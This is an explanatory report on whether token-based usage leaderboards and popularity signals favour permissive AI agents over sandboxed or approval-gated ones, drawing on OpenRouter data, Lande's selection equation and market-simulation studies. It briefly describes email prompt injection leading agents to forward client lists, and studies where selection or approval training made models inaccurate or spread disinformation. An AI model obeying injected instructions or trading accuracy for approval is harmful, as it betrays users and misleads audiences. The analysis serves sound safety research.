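# Do usage leaderboards favour permissive AI agents over bounded ones?

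## What are usage leaderboards, and what makes an AI agent bounded?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. People use agents to write software, search the web, book travel and answer email. A usage leaderboard ranks these agents, or the models inside them, by measures of use such as how much text they process, how often people download them or how many developers bookmark them. A benchmark, by contrast, ranks systems by their scores on a fixed set of tasks.

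Agents differ widely in what they may do to a user's computer and accounts. Some stop before every risky step or work in a sealed-off part of the machine. Others can reach the user's files, passwords and money as soon as they are installed. Usage leaderboards don't show this difference. If agents with few limits also tend to be more popular, the rankings could unintentionally help them spread instead of more careful designs. Whether this happens is an open question.

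Researchers do not agree on exactly what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four properties instead of a single definition. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things, with write access to a computer and a choice of tools, which rules out a chatbot that only answers questions. And it must handle vague requests across a range of tasks.

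### From a request to an action

Suppose an accountant comes back from two weeks' leave to 400 unread emails. She asks her agent to clear her inbox, file the newsletters, answer anything about appointments, and leave the rest for her.

The model is the part of an agent that handles language. It is a program trained on a very large amount of text, and it takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The companies that run models count and bill usage in tokens. A model cannot open a mailbox without a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and permissions. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two well-known names in the usage rankings, are harnesses. OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many models, describes OpenClaw as connecting to a user's messaging apps and then running commands, managing files and sending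 emails.

The accountant's harness first assembles a long text from standing instructions, a description of each tool (list messages, read a message, file a message, send a message) and her request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a short, structured line that calls the tool for listing unread messages. The harness detects the call, logs in to the mail server with the accountant's credentials, fetches the list and adds it to the text. Then it sends everything back to the model, which outputs a call to read the first email, and so on. As OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) explains, an agent re-sends its whole context at every step, including the tool definitions, the files it has read and every earlier tool call. The loop ends when the model outputs a message with no tool call.

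Around the fortieth email, a client asks to move Thursday's meeting. The model outputs a call to the sending tool, with the client's address and a polite reply. The reply is only text until the harness runs the call and sends it.

Most of the safety questions are about that gap between output and action. An agent's authority is what it can reach and change: files, the network, credentials, accounts, money, and the shell (the command line, from which a program can start almost any other program). Authority comes from the harness and the credentials the user has provided. Switching to a smarter model doesn't add authority, though the smarter model may make fuller use of what the agent already has.

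### Three ways to bound an agent

The most direct way to bound an agent is to limit its authority. The accountant could let the agent read and file messages and write drafts, but not send anything. The harness can leave out the sending tool, but if the agent also has a shell and a password that gives full access to the mailbox, the model could write a script that sends mail without that tool. The limit is stronger if the mail provider issues a credential that covers only reading, filing and drafting, because the server will then reject the script's attempts to send mail.

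An approval prompt is a request that a person allow an action before the agent takes it. The agent can still send replies, but the harness pauses before running each call, shows the accountant the reply and the recipient, and waits for her to click. This check works only if she pays attention, and with forty replies to approve, she may be clicking without reading by the thirtieth. She may also switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without prompts. Staufer and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work that describes autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. On that scale, switching on auto-approve moves the accountant from approver to something close to observer, though the product's name stays the same.

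A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's commands run without reaching the rest of the machine. Suppose thirty of the emails have spreadsheets attached, and the model writes a program to extract the totals. In a sandbox, the program can access only copies of those spreadsheets. If a bug makes it delete every file it can find, the accountant loses only the copies. A sandbox of this kind does not stop a badly judged email, such as a reply to the wrong client, because the mail tool is meant to have effects outside the machine.

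Containment, in the strict sense, means technical limits on an agent's effects that hold whatever the model outputs. A narrow credential and a well-built sandbox both qualify. An approval prompt qualifies only in part, because a person can approve anything. A standing instruction such as "never delete anything" does not qualify, because it works only if the model complies. The distinction matters particularly for email, where strangers write much of what the model reads. A message can contain instructions for the agent to forward the client list to an outside address, and models sometimes follow them. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to send mail, the worst it can do by email is write a strange draft.

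In their survey, Staufer and colleagues record approval requirements under autonomy and control, and sandboxing under safety and evaluation. An agent can have either without the other. Here, a bounded agent is one whose authority is limited, whose risky actions need approval, or whose effects are confined. A permissive agent has wide authority by default and few checks on using it. Users can tighten or loosen the restrictions on almost any harness, so the fairest comparison is between default configurations, meaning the permissions and checks in force after installation, before the user changes anything.

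### Capable and bounded at once

How well an agent does the work and how much it may do unchecked are separate properties, and any combination of them is possible. A bounded agent can therefore be very capable. The accountant's agent could have the best model on the market, a credential for reading, filing and drafting, and a sandbox for the spreadsheets. It could sort all 400 messages, find that one client has paid the same invoice twice, and draft forty replies in her usual tone for her to read and send. An agent with a poor model and full control of the mailbox, the shell and her bank login would be much less capable but much more dangerous.

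Limits can make an agent less useful, most of all in long jobs that nobody watches. Reading and summarising 400 emails doesn't require sending any, so a limit on sending makes no difference. But if the accountant wants her inbox cleared overnight, an agent that has to wait for her approval forty times cannot do it. How often users want that kind of job is an empirical question. Boundedness is also always a matter of degree, because a system with no write access would not count as an agent under the Index's criteria.

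### The popularity signals

Token rankings are the best-known usage leaderboards for agents. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* orders models by tokens processed and presents the result as a guide to which models developers use. A companion list ranks apps and agents the same way. One snapshot of that list had Hermes Agent first with 52.9 trillion tokens, followed by Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) with 46.6 trillion and the open-source Kilo Code with 22.9 trillion. Hermes Agent had by then passed OpenClaw in daily tokens, which *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reported as news.

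Developers join the app list voluntarily, by having their app identify itself in each request, according to OpenRouter's *App attribution*. They must supply a web address and can add a display name and a category such as "personal-agent". None of the fields concerns permissions. Developers can also keep a new app hidden. OpenRouter promotes the list partly as a way to showcase an app to other developers. This is decent evidence that it expects developers to want a place on the list, but it doesn't show that being listed brings in users.

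GitHub stars are the older signal. Anyone with an account on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, can star a project to bookmark it and show mild approval. Starring takes one click and doesn't require ever having run the software. Researchers still use star counts. Staufer and colleagues, for example, accepted 20,000 stars as a sign of public interest in an open-source agent, alongside a threshold of 10,000 web searches.

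Download counts come from software package registries and marketplaces for skills. A skill is an installable add-on of instructions and scripts that an agent follows with the authority it already has. The count goes up when a machine fetches the file, whether or not anybody uses it.

Showcase pages collect users' accounts of what an agent has done for them, and viral demonstrations show similar tasks in short videos. A clip of an agent negotiating a car purchase overnight is probably more entertaining than one of an agent repeatedly stopping to ask permission, so this signal may favour permissive agents more directly than the others do.

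Some companies also rank their own employees by the tokens they consume, on the theory that heavy users get more out of AI. These internal rankings pressure the person using the agent more than the company that built it.

If the accountant had disabled sending on her agent, or set it to auto-approve everything, all the product rankings would still list it under the same name, with no indication of her settings.

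### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Each month OpenRouter classifies its API keys (the credentials that identify a program's account) as agentic, human or mixed. The classification depends on how often a key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. Agentic keys produced 76% of the platform's tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The month's total was 790 trillion tokens, nearly 25 times January's. *State of AI*, a study from the venture capital firm a16z, put the platform's volume in mid-2025 at just over 100 trillion tokens a year.

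The 76% is agents' share of tokens, not of users or tasks, and it overstates how much of the work agents do because they re-send so much text. OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, a piece built around OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, put the company's traffic at roughly 1% of the world's use of AI models, when the company expected about 28 trillion tokens a week. October's total works out at nearly 180 trillion a week, so OpenRouter's share may well have grown. The jump from 8% to 76% is too large to be noise, but agents' share could be quite different among customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

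### Three links in the claim

The claim that leaderboards favour permissive agents bundles together three statements, and they need separate tests.

One claim is that popular agents are more permissive than unpopular ones. This can be tested by comparing the default configurations of agents at different ranks at a single point in time. If the top agents are no more permissive than the rest, the rankings have no permissive advantage to amplify, and the claim fails. If they are more permissive, the comparison won't explain why. Users might dislike approval prompts, or an agent that never stops to ask might run for longer and use more tokens, which would raise it in a token ranking without adding any users.

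Another claim is that rankings cause adoption as well as record it. But an agent may top a list because thousands of people had already heard about it from colleagues, in which case deleting the list would not affect its adoption. A high rank followed by rapid growth cannot settle the question, since whatever produced the rank could also produce the growth. Better evidence would come from cases where an agent became more or less visible for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change in how a site sorts its list.

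If both of those hold, the mix of agents in use shifts towards permissive ones, even if no individual agent changes. A much stronger version of the claim adds that builders respond to the rankings by widening default permissions, removing approval prompts or shipping with auto-approve switched on. Evidence for this would come from release histories and the reasons developers give for their changes, but it is easy to misread. A developer who removes approval prompts may be chasing a higher rank, or may have just built a sandbox good enough to make most of the prompts unnecessary. In the second case, the agent would interrupt its user less than before while being more tightly contained.

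## What does a token ranking measure?

Whether a ranking can favour permissive agents depends on what raises an agent's position in it. OpenRouter runs the best-known token rankings and publishes most of its method, so its lists of models and apps are the natural ones to examine. Both are based on token counts, which rise when more people use an agent. They also rise when the same people leave the agent running for longer, when the agent re-reads more text at each step, and when a price cut gives people less reason to avoid wasting tokens.

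### From a request to a rank

Suppose a developer connects a coding agent to OpenRouter and picks a model from DeepSeek. At each step, the agent sends text to OpenRouter, which forwards it to a provider (a company that runs the model on its servers) and passes the answer back. The provider reports how many tokens the model read and wrote, and OpenRouter adds both counts to the model's total. It publishes the fifty models with the largest totals each day and combines the rest into a single row.

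The app list covers only part of the traffic behind the model list because developers join it voluntarily. OpenRouter adds up each app's tokens over a chosen period, leaving out hidden and private apps and combining the traffic of apps that use more than one name. A second ordering, "trending", subtracts an app's average over the previous three periods from its tokens in the current one. This favours large apps because it measures growth in absolute tokens. An app that rises from a steady 10 trillion tokens to 12 trillion ranks above one that rises from zero to 1 trillion.

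The app list also includes products other than agents. In March 2026, a character-chat site ranked fifth and a video editor seventh in OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings*.

OpenRouter's count excludes traffic that goes straight to a model's developer. Someone who runs Claude Code on an Anthropic subscription, for example, adds nothing to Claude Code's total. An agent whose users mostly connect through OpenRouter will therefore look bigger than an equally popular agent whose users don't. OpenRouter estimates that it handles about 1% of the world's AI traffic, split roughly evenly, according to SaaStr, between the United States and everywhere else. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, writes that developers and others eager to use the newest models dominate OpenRouter's customer base.

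Even within that traffic, small gaps mean little, because each provider splits text into tokens differently. OpenRouter warns that one provider's count is not directly comparable with another's. In the first week of December 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash had 4.64 trillion tokens and Nemotron 3 Ultra had 4.56 trillion, a difference that the splitting alone could produce. The Nemotron entry is also a free version, and the ranking counts its tokens the same as paid ones.

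### Counting the same text many times

Most of the tokens agents use are repeated context. Providers store, or cache, the part of an agent's re-sent context that the model has already processed and charge less for it, but the discount doesn't reduce the token count. According to OpenRouter, cached text made up just under 90% of agentic tokens in September 2026, up from about 60% in January. New input accounted for most of the rest, and the model's output, including its reasoning, for around 1%. When people type to a model themselves, output is about 12% of tokens.

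On Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's mid-priced models, a million tokens in roughly those agentic proportions cost about 51 cents with caching and would cost $2.08 without it. So a large token total can cost much less than the headline price suggests.

Re-sending also gives long runs disproportionately high scores. Say the first call in a run has *c* tokens and every later call adds *a* more. A run of *n* calls then uses *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, and the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With 10,000 tokens to start and 1,000 more at each step, one unbroken run of 100 calls uses 5.95 million tokens. Splitting the same 100 calls into ten equal runs uses 1.45 million, about a quarter as many. Many harnesses shorten or summarise a long context, which weakens the effect without removing it.

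### Agent, mixed or human

The figure that agents produced 76% of OpenRouter's tokens in October relies on labels from a separate calculation, and neither ranking depends on those labels. According to a Chinese account of the method on the news site Ifeng, 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), OpenRouter weights seven behavioural signals and combines them into one score for each key. By this method, agents first used more tokens than people on 6 February 2026, and by the last week of September they used about seven times as many.

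One of the signals is how quickly requests follow one another, and an agent that keeps stopping for approval leaves long gaps between them, much as a person does while reading and typing. According to the same Ifeng report, people still start many agent tasks, and approval steps often interrupt them. Some of the most closely supervised agents may therefore be classified as "mixed" or even "human", depending on how much weight speed carries. If they are, the agentic share partly measures how little agents wait.

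### An agent that waits and one that doesn't

The accountant from the previous section now has ten years of invoices to match against bank records, far more than any agent could finish in a month. Suppose four agents run the same model on this job and differ only in their limits, and every call uses 50,000 tokens, including the re-sent context. An agent that asks for approval makes 60 calls a day, because it spends most of the day waiting for her to return to her desk, while an agent that never asks makes 600.

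| Reach of the agent | Waits for approval? | Calls a day | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her whole computer and accounts | Yes | 60 | 3 million |
| Her whole computer and accounts | No | 600 | 30 million |
| Sandbox with copies of the records | Yes | 60 | 3 million |
| Sandbox with copies of the records | No | 600 | 30 million |

Waiting for approval lowers an agent's score on a token ranking by nine-tenths, but running in a sandbox doesn't lower it. A well-confined agent that runs all night therefore ranks the same as one that runs just as long and could empty its user's bank account.

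The tenfold gap is an assumption, and it holds only if the job never runs out. If the whole job took 600 calls, the agent that never waits would finish in a day and the one that waits would finish in ten, so over a month both would score 30 million. Real sandboxes can also change the number of calls a little. When a sandbox blocks a command, the model usually gets an error message and tries something else, which adds calls, or it gives up, which removes them.

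Some of the extra tokens may go towards useful work. If each call matches one invoice, the agents that never wait match ten times as many invoices, and their higher rank is fair. But an agent that gets stuck and checks the same invoice 600 times also scores 30 million tokens.

In the table, removing the approval prompts raises the score tenfold, whether or not the developer also adds a good sandbox. Leaving out the sandbox is much less work, so it is the easier way for a developer to climb the list.

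### Do more capable models rank higher?

If token rankings mostly reflected capability, the best agents would rank highest whatever their permissions, and the rest of this report might not matter much. This is easier to test for model rankings than for agent rankings, because independent firms score models on benchmarks.

In the week to 7 December 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's token ranking with 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. An earlier version of the same model came second, and GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came third. "Flash" is a common label for a smaller, faster and cheaper model. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, was fourth with 9.82 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the leader's total. The top ten had no model from Anthropic's Fable line, OpenAI's Astra line or Google's Gemini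 family, which include the strongest models available to the public.

Comparing models from the same company is more informative because the maker stays constant. GLM 5.3 Flash had more than three times as many tokens as the full GLM 5.3. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna ranked sixth, while GPT-6 Astra was not in the top ten.

*Smartest isn't most used* (2026), a regression by the automated website The Stochastic Parrot, tests the relationship more formally. It covers 26 models that had a score on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top fifty at least once between 3 October and 1 November. Each extra point on the index was associated with about 1.5% fewer tokens, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest but ranked fifth in use, and GPT-6 Astra scored second-highest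 but ranked twentieth. The most used model in the sample, GLM 5.3 Flash, scored below the median.

That flat line is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from half as many tokens to one and a half times as many for a model that scores ten points higher. All 26 models had reached the top fifty, so the analysis cannot show whether weak models fail to get that far. Some scores are for a single effort setting, such as Kimi K3 on "low", while the model's token total probably covers every setting its users chose.

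The sample also seems to leave out the two most used models. OpenRouter's thirty-day totals in December include percentage changes, which can be used to calculate totals for the previous thirty days, nearly the same period the regression covers. In that period, the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had about 135 trillion tokens and the older one 98 trillion. The same calculation gives about 58 trillion for GLM 5.3 Flash, supposedly the leader, which is close to the regression's 55 trillion, so the estimates look sound. The DeepSeek models were probably left out because the data had no benchmark scores for them. Their usage is so far above the rest that including them could tilt the regression line either way, depending on their scores. The results suggest that capability isn't a strong guide to rank among popular models, but whether it has a weak influence remains unclear.

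Price is a better explanation. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) used about six weeks of OpenRouter data and found that roughly 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, while 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more. The Stochastic Parrot's estimate also suggests that cheaper models get more use, but it covers only 26 models, so the result could be due to chance.

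A price cut can move a model up a token ranking even if nobody spends more. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens, and cut its prices for output and cached text by the same proportion (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026). A customer with a fixed monthly budget could then buy five times as many tokens. OpenRouter as a whole shows a similar pattern. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens on the platform rose 44-fold while spending rose only 7.6-fold (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). In the latest four-week comparison, token use grew by 39% and spending hardly grew.

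A ranking by money would probably look quite different. Suppose the cheap models in Selland's data cost 20 cents on average and the expensive ones $5. The cheap models' 80% of tokens would then bring in almost the same revenue as the expensive models' 3.3%. In CodeSOTA (2026), a weaker source with data from April, premium models account for most of the spending.

None of this necessarily applies to the app list, since a harness is a separate product from the model inside it. But the model's price can affect the harness's rank. An agent that runs on a cheap model by default can use many more tokens for the same money than one that runs on an expensive model, and it will then rank higher even if the other agent does better work.

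### Tokenmaxxing at Meta

The clearest case of people working to raise a token count comes from Meta, where an employee built an internal leaderboard in early 2026 to track token use by the company's more than 85,000 staff. The leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's Claude, displayed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". In 30 days, total use passed 60 trillion tokens and the top user reached 281 billion, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information.

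Employees used about 700 million tokens each on average, and the winner used roughly 400 times that. At 50,000 tokens per call, 281 billion tokens in 30 days is more than two calls every second, day and night. No one can read approval prompts at that speed, so the total must have come from agents running in parallel with nobody checking each step, or from calls far larger than 50,000 tokens.

Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to push up their totals, a practice known in Silicon Valley as "tokenmaxxing". The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* compares ranking employees by token use to judging a truck driver by the fuel burned. OpenAI also has an employee leaderboard, and its top user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer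 on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

Heavy token use may well correlate with good work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But nobody has published figures to support such claims, and token counts can't provide that evidence because they also rise when an agent does nothing useful.

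Claudeonomics came down two days after the news broke. According to the notice on the page, this was because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said that the employee had taken it down without being asked. So the closure is not evidence that Meta thought the measure was bad. Meta already had a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

The episode shows that people leave agents unattended for longer when the score is visible and somebody else pays. It doesn't show that anyone gave those agents wider access to files or accounts, and neither Munis nor The Decoder reports what limits the agents had. The people involved were also employees whose managers had told them that "AI-driven impact" was a core expectation for the year. Developers on OpenRouter, by contrast, have to pay for the tokens they use to pad an app's total.

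### The case for counting use

The main argument for usage data is that developers pay for the tokens they use. Selland describes OpenRouter's figures as "revealed preference", an economist's term for what people's choices and spending show they want, as opposed to what they claim to want. Opinion polls and marketing can't show this. He explains the popularity of cheap models with an idea from the business theorist Clayton Christensen, who argued that once a leading product performs better than most customers need, they stop paying for further improvement and products start to compete on price and convenience. On this view, benchmark scores and token counts are weakly linked because many developers have tried the strong models and decided they don't need them for most jobs, so the weak link isn't a defect in the ranking.

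Usage is also harder to raise through training than a test score. A company can raise a benchmark score by training a model on similar questions, without making the model much more useful. But thousands of developers won't keep paying for a model that fails at their work.

Both arguments are good, but low token prices limit them. In March, twentieth place on OpenRouter's overall app list took 2.78 billion tokens, apparently in a day. That many tokens would cost about $150 at GPT-5.6 Luna's reduced prices, assuming the usual agentic mix of cached and new text. Traffic has grown so much since then that the same place surely costs more today, and there is no sign that anyone has bought one. Still, a token total is weaker proof of genuine demand than it would be if tokens were expensive, and the use of free models doesn't show that anyone is willing to pay.

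Researchers have begun to argue for measures of use that don't count tokens. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI systems by market share and retention (whether users come back), as well as by the usual tests of accuracy. They argue that benchmarks evaluate each system in isolation, while real users try several, remember which ones failed them, and switch.

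To illustrate this, they simulated a small market in which ten artificial users chose among six models to answer factual questions. At each step, five of the users asked one question each. A user who got a correct answer became more likely to choose that model again, but some choices were random so that the other models would still be used. After 100 steps, the researchers added a seventh model and ran another 100. They compared each model's share of the questions with a "fair" share, proportional to its score on the same benchmark questions.

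The best model by that benchmark, Qwen3, won both versions of the experiment. When it was there from the start, it got 51.6% of the questions in the first half, against a fair share of 33.3%. When it arrived late, it got 36%, against a fair share of 28.9%. Results for the models behind it were less predictable. Llama 3.3 had the third-best benchmark score but came sixth of seven after Qwen3's late arrival. Kim and colleagues also conclude that latecomers do poorly once one model dominates, but the evidence is thin, since DeepSeek V3.2 arrived late in such a market and got 12%, only slightly below its fair share of 13.2%.

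The simulation has only ten users, so the exact shares are not very reliable. The users also respond only to whether an answer is correct, which leaves out cost, impatience and the risk that a model deletes their files. Still, the simulation illustrates that a popularity ranking can exaggerate real differences in quality, so the leader's margin is a poor measure of how much better it is.

Kim and colleagues measure market share as a share of questions, and each question counts once however many tokens the answer takes. OpenRouter already publishes a somewhat similar figure, the median cost of a session for certain harnesses, which lets readers compare different harnesses running the same model. Neither measure records permissions or confinement, but running longer does not in itself improve an agent's standing on either, as it does on a token total.

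Measuring retention would give different results for the accountant's four agents than the table above. If she keeps using the agent that asks for approval, even though it matches her invoices more slowly, it retains its user as well as the others do, on a tenth of the tokens. If the prompts annoy her enough to make her switch, its retention falls, and that would be evidence that she prefers an agent that doesn't ask.

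## How could a market favour permissive agents if no one rewards permissiveness?

Someone choosing an agent from a usage ranking may not care about its permissions. Permissive agents could still spread if whatever attracts people to an agent tends to come with wide permissions. Plant and animal breeders often see the same effect when they select for one trait and find that others have changed too. Evolutionary biologists have an equation that predicts the size of those changes.

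### Three conditions for selection

Selection makes variants that leave more copies more common. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require DNA. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that many markets meet them, since products differ, new ones descend from old ones, and buyers decide which lines continue.

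Agents vary because people change them. When developers publish a harness's code, anyone can make a fork, a copy they can develop separately. One fork may ask for approval before every shell command, while another asks only before deleting files. Users create more variation by changing their settings.

Inheritance happens when someone copies code, a prompt or a settings file. A new fork starts with its parent's default configuration, including its permissions. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats inherited agent configurations as the counterpart of heritable characteristics in biology. But some differences don't pass on. If the accountant switches on auto-approve, a colleague who then installs the same agent from its website gets the original defaults, unless she sends him her settings file.

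For agents, unequal spread means that people install, keep and copy some versions more than others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts the choices of developers, consumers and regulators as selection pressures because they affect which systems people use, ban or copy. It distinguishes these from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing can adapt. For example, two agents whose code never changes can compete for the same users without either becoming more permissive.

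Software also inherits features from outside its own lineage. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies often combine features from several earlier products, including their rivals'. A developer can copy another harness's auto-approve mode and leave the rest, so a single release can separate traits that usually occur together.

### A trait that rises without reward

A correlated trait is one that changes under selection because it varies together with the trait that selection rewards. The biologist Russell Lande published the standard equation for this in 1979:

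Δz = Gβ

Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation, which for agents means one round of copying. G is a grid with the traits' variances (how widely agents differ on each trait) on its diagonal and their covariances (how far two traits rise and fall together) in the other cells. G counts only differences that copies inherit, so it leaves out the accountant's private settings unless she shares them. β is a list of selection gradients, one per trait. Each gradient is how much more an agent spreads with one more unit of that trait when the other traits stay the same.

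Take two traits, usage and permissiveness. Usage here means the tokens that a typical installation processes, and spread means how many people install or copy the agent. Let both variances be 1, so that the unit for each trait is one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. Let the covariance be 0.6. Suppose the selection gradient on usage is 0.5, perhaps because people pick agents from the top of a token ranking. An agent one unit above average in usage then leaves 50% more copies than the average agent. The gradient on permissiveness is zero, so two agents with equal usage spread equally fast whatever their permissions. The equation gives:

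Change in usage = (1 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.5

Change in permissiveness = (0.6 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) = 0.3

Permissiveness rises by 0.3 although nobody selected for it. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits each trait's change into a direct part, from selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, from selection on other traits that covary with it. Here the whole rise in permissiveness is indirect.

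A direct penalty on permissiveness can cancel this effect. If each unit of permissiveness lowers an agent's spread by 0.3, the change in permissiveness becomes (0.6 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.3), which is zero. Usage then rises by 0.32 instead of 0.5, because some heavily used agents are permissive and now spread less. A public containment score could supply that penalty if enough people acted on it.

| Covariance of usage and permissiveness | Selection on permissiveness | Change in usage | Change in permissiveness |
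|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0 | None | +0.5 | 0 |
| −0.6 | None | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.32 | 0 |

All these numbers are illustrative. The equation shows that permissiveness can spread even if no one rewards it, but whether it does depends on the sign of the covariance, which someone has to measure. If the covariance is negative, the same ranking would make agents more bounded.

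The accountant's four agents from the previous section show how either sign could arise. An agent that never asked for approval used ten times as many tokens as one that did, while a sandbox made no difference to the count. Suppose there are 100 such agents, half sandboxed and half with full access to her computer, and half of each group never ask for approval. If people copy agents in proportion to their tokens, the share that never asks rises from 50% to 91% in one round, while the share without a sandbox stays at 50%.

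Now suppose that developers who remove approval prompts usually skip the sandbox as well, so that 40 of the 50 agents that never ask have no sandbox, compared with 10 of the 50 that do ask. After one round of copying, 75% of agents have no sandbox. If developers instead remove prompts mainly after building a good sandbox, so that only 10 of the agents that never ask lack one, compared with 40 of those that do ask, the figure falls to 25%. Prompts disappear at the same rate in both cases, so whether sandboxes disappear too depends on whether the developers who remove prompts also tend to skip the sandbox.

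The equation covers only the traits that someone has measured (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014), which limits its use for real agents. Suppose people choose agents because they are easy to set up, and the easiest ones are also permissive. Someone who left ease of setup out of the analysis could then wrongly conclude that people were rewarding permissiveness itself.

### Twenty agents and an arithmetic test

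Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced a correlated response in real language models. Each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts (standing instructions). In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

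When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude did the rewording. It was instructed to introduce variation and had no information about the market.

The researchers set up two markets. One fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and let them use tokens for free, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. The other ignored wrong answers and charged one unit per output token, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. A neutral condition had no money. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. Each condition had ten runs.

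| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although accuracy played no part in that market. Claude does long multiplication more reliably when it writes out the steps, but the surviving prompts told it not to. One read "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was about as strong within each condition, which suggests that it comes from the model and existed before selection began.

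The agents could not have been trying to save money, because the researchers never told them how payment worked and gave them no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The population changed because agents with expensive prompts went bankrupt and agents with cheap prompts left copies. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant, but at 29 percentage points it was about half the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy, which is too large to ignore. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewords them, which would encourage more working and better answers without any selection. If so, some of the improvement in the accuracy market came from the rewording. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection because it went against that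 drift. Developers of real harnesses also use AI to write code, so a gradual loosening of default permissions wouldn't be evidence of selection without some idea of how the defaults would have drifted anyway.

The result has little direct bearing on leaderboards. The simulated market charged agents for tokens, whereas a token leaderboard credits them. Because longer working went with better answers, a market that paid for tokens would probably have made the agents more accurate. The simulated market also counted only output tokens, which make up about 1% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter. Nobody measured permissiveness, and every agent had the same single tool, for submitting an answer, so there were no differences in authority for selection to act on.

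Pilgrim and colleagues add that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them, so they expect selection to favour agents that use fewer. Customers who pay for tokens have a reason to prefer such agents, but developers who want a high rank have a reason to build agents that use more. The experiment doesn't test which pressure is stronger. The researchers also chose two traits they already knew were linked, so the result can't show how common such links are.

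### Models trained for approval

Stars, showcase pages and viral demonstrations depend more on whether people like what they see than token counts do. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, when training rewards them for winning approval.

The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people, who commented on both versions and chose between them. In one method, El and Zou trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In another, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had the larger GPT-4o check new messages for five kinds of harm, such as misdescribing a product or spreading disinformation.

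Both methods generally made the models more persuasive. Harm became more common in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of harm. The sharpest increase was in the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In a head-to-head contest, the audience preferred the trained Qwen's posts to the original's about 57.5% of the time. In one of El and Zou's examples, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

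Llama was the exception. Its disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the second method, even though its posts became more popular. In terms of Lande's equation, the covariance between approval and disinformation seems to be negative for Llama and positive for the other model on the same task. That is a good reason not to assume that the covariance for permissiveness is positive or negative.

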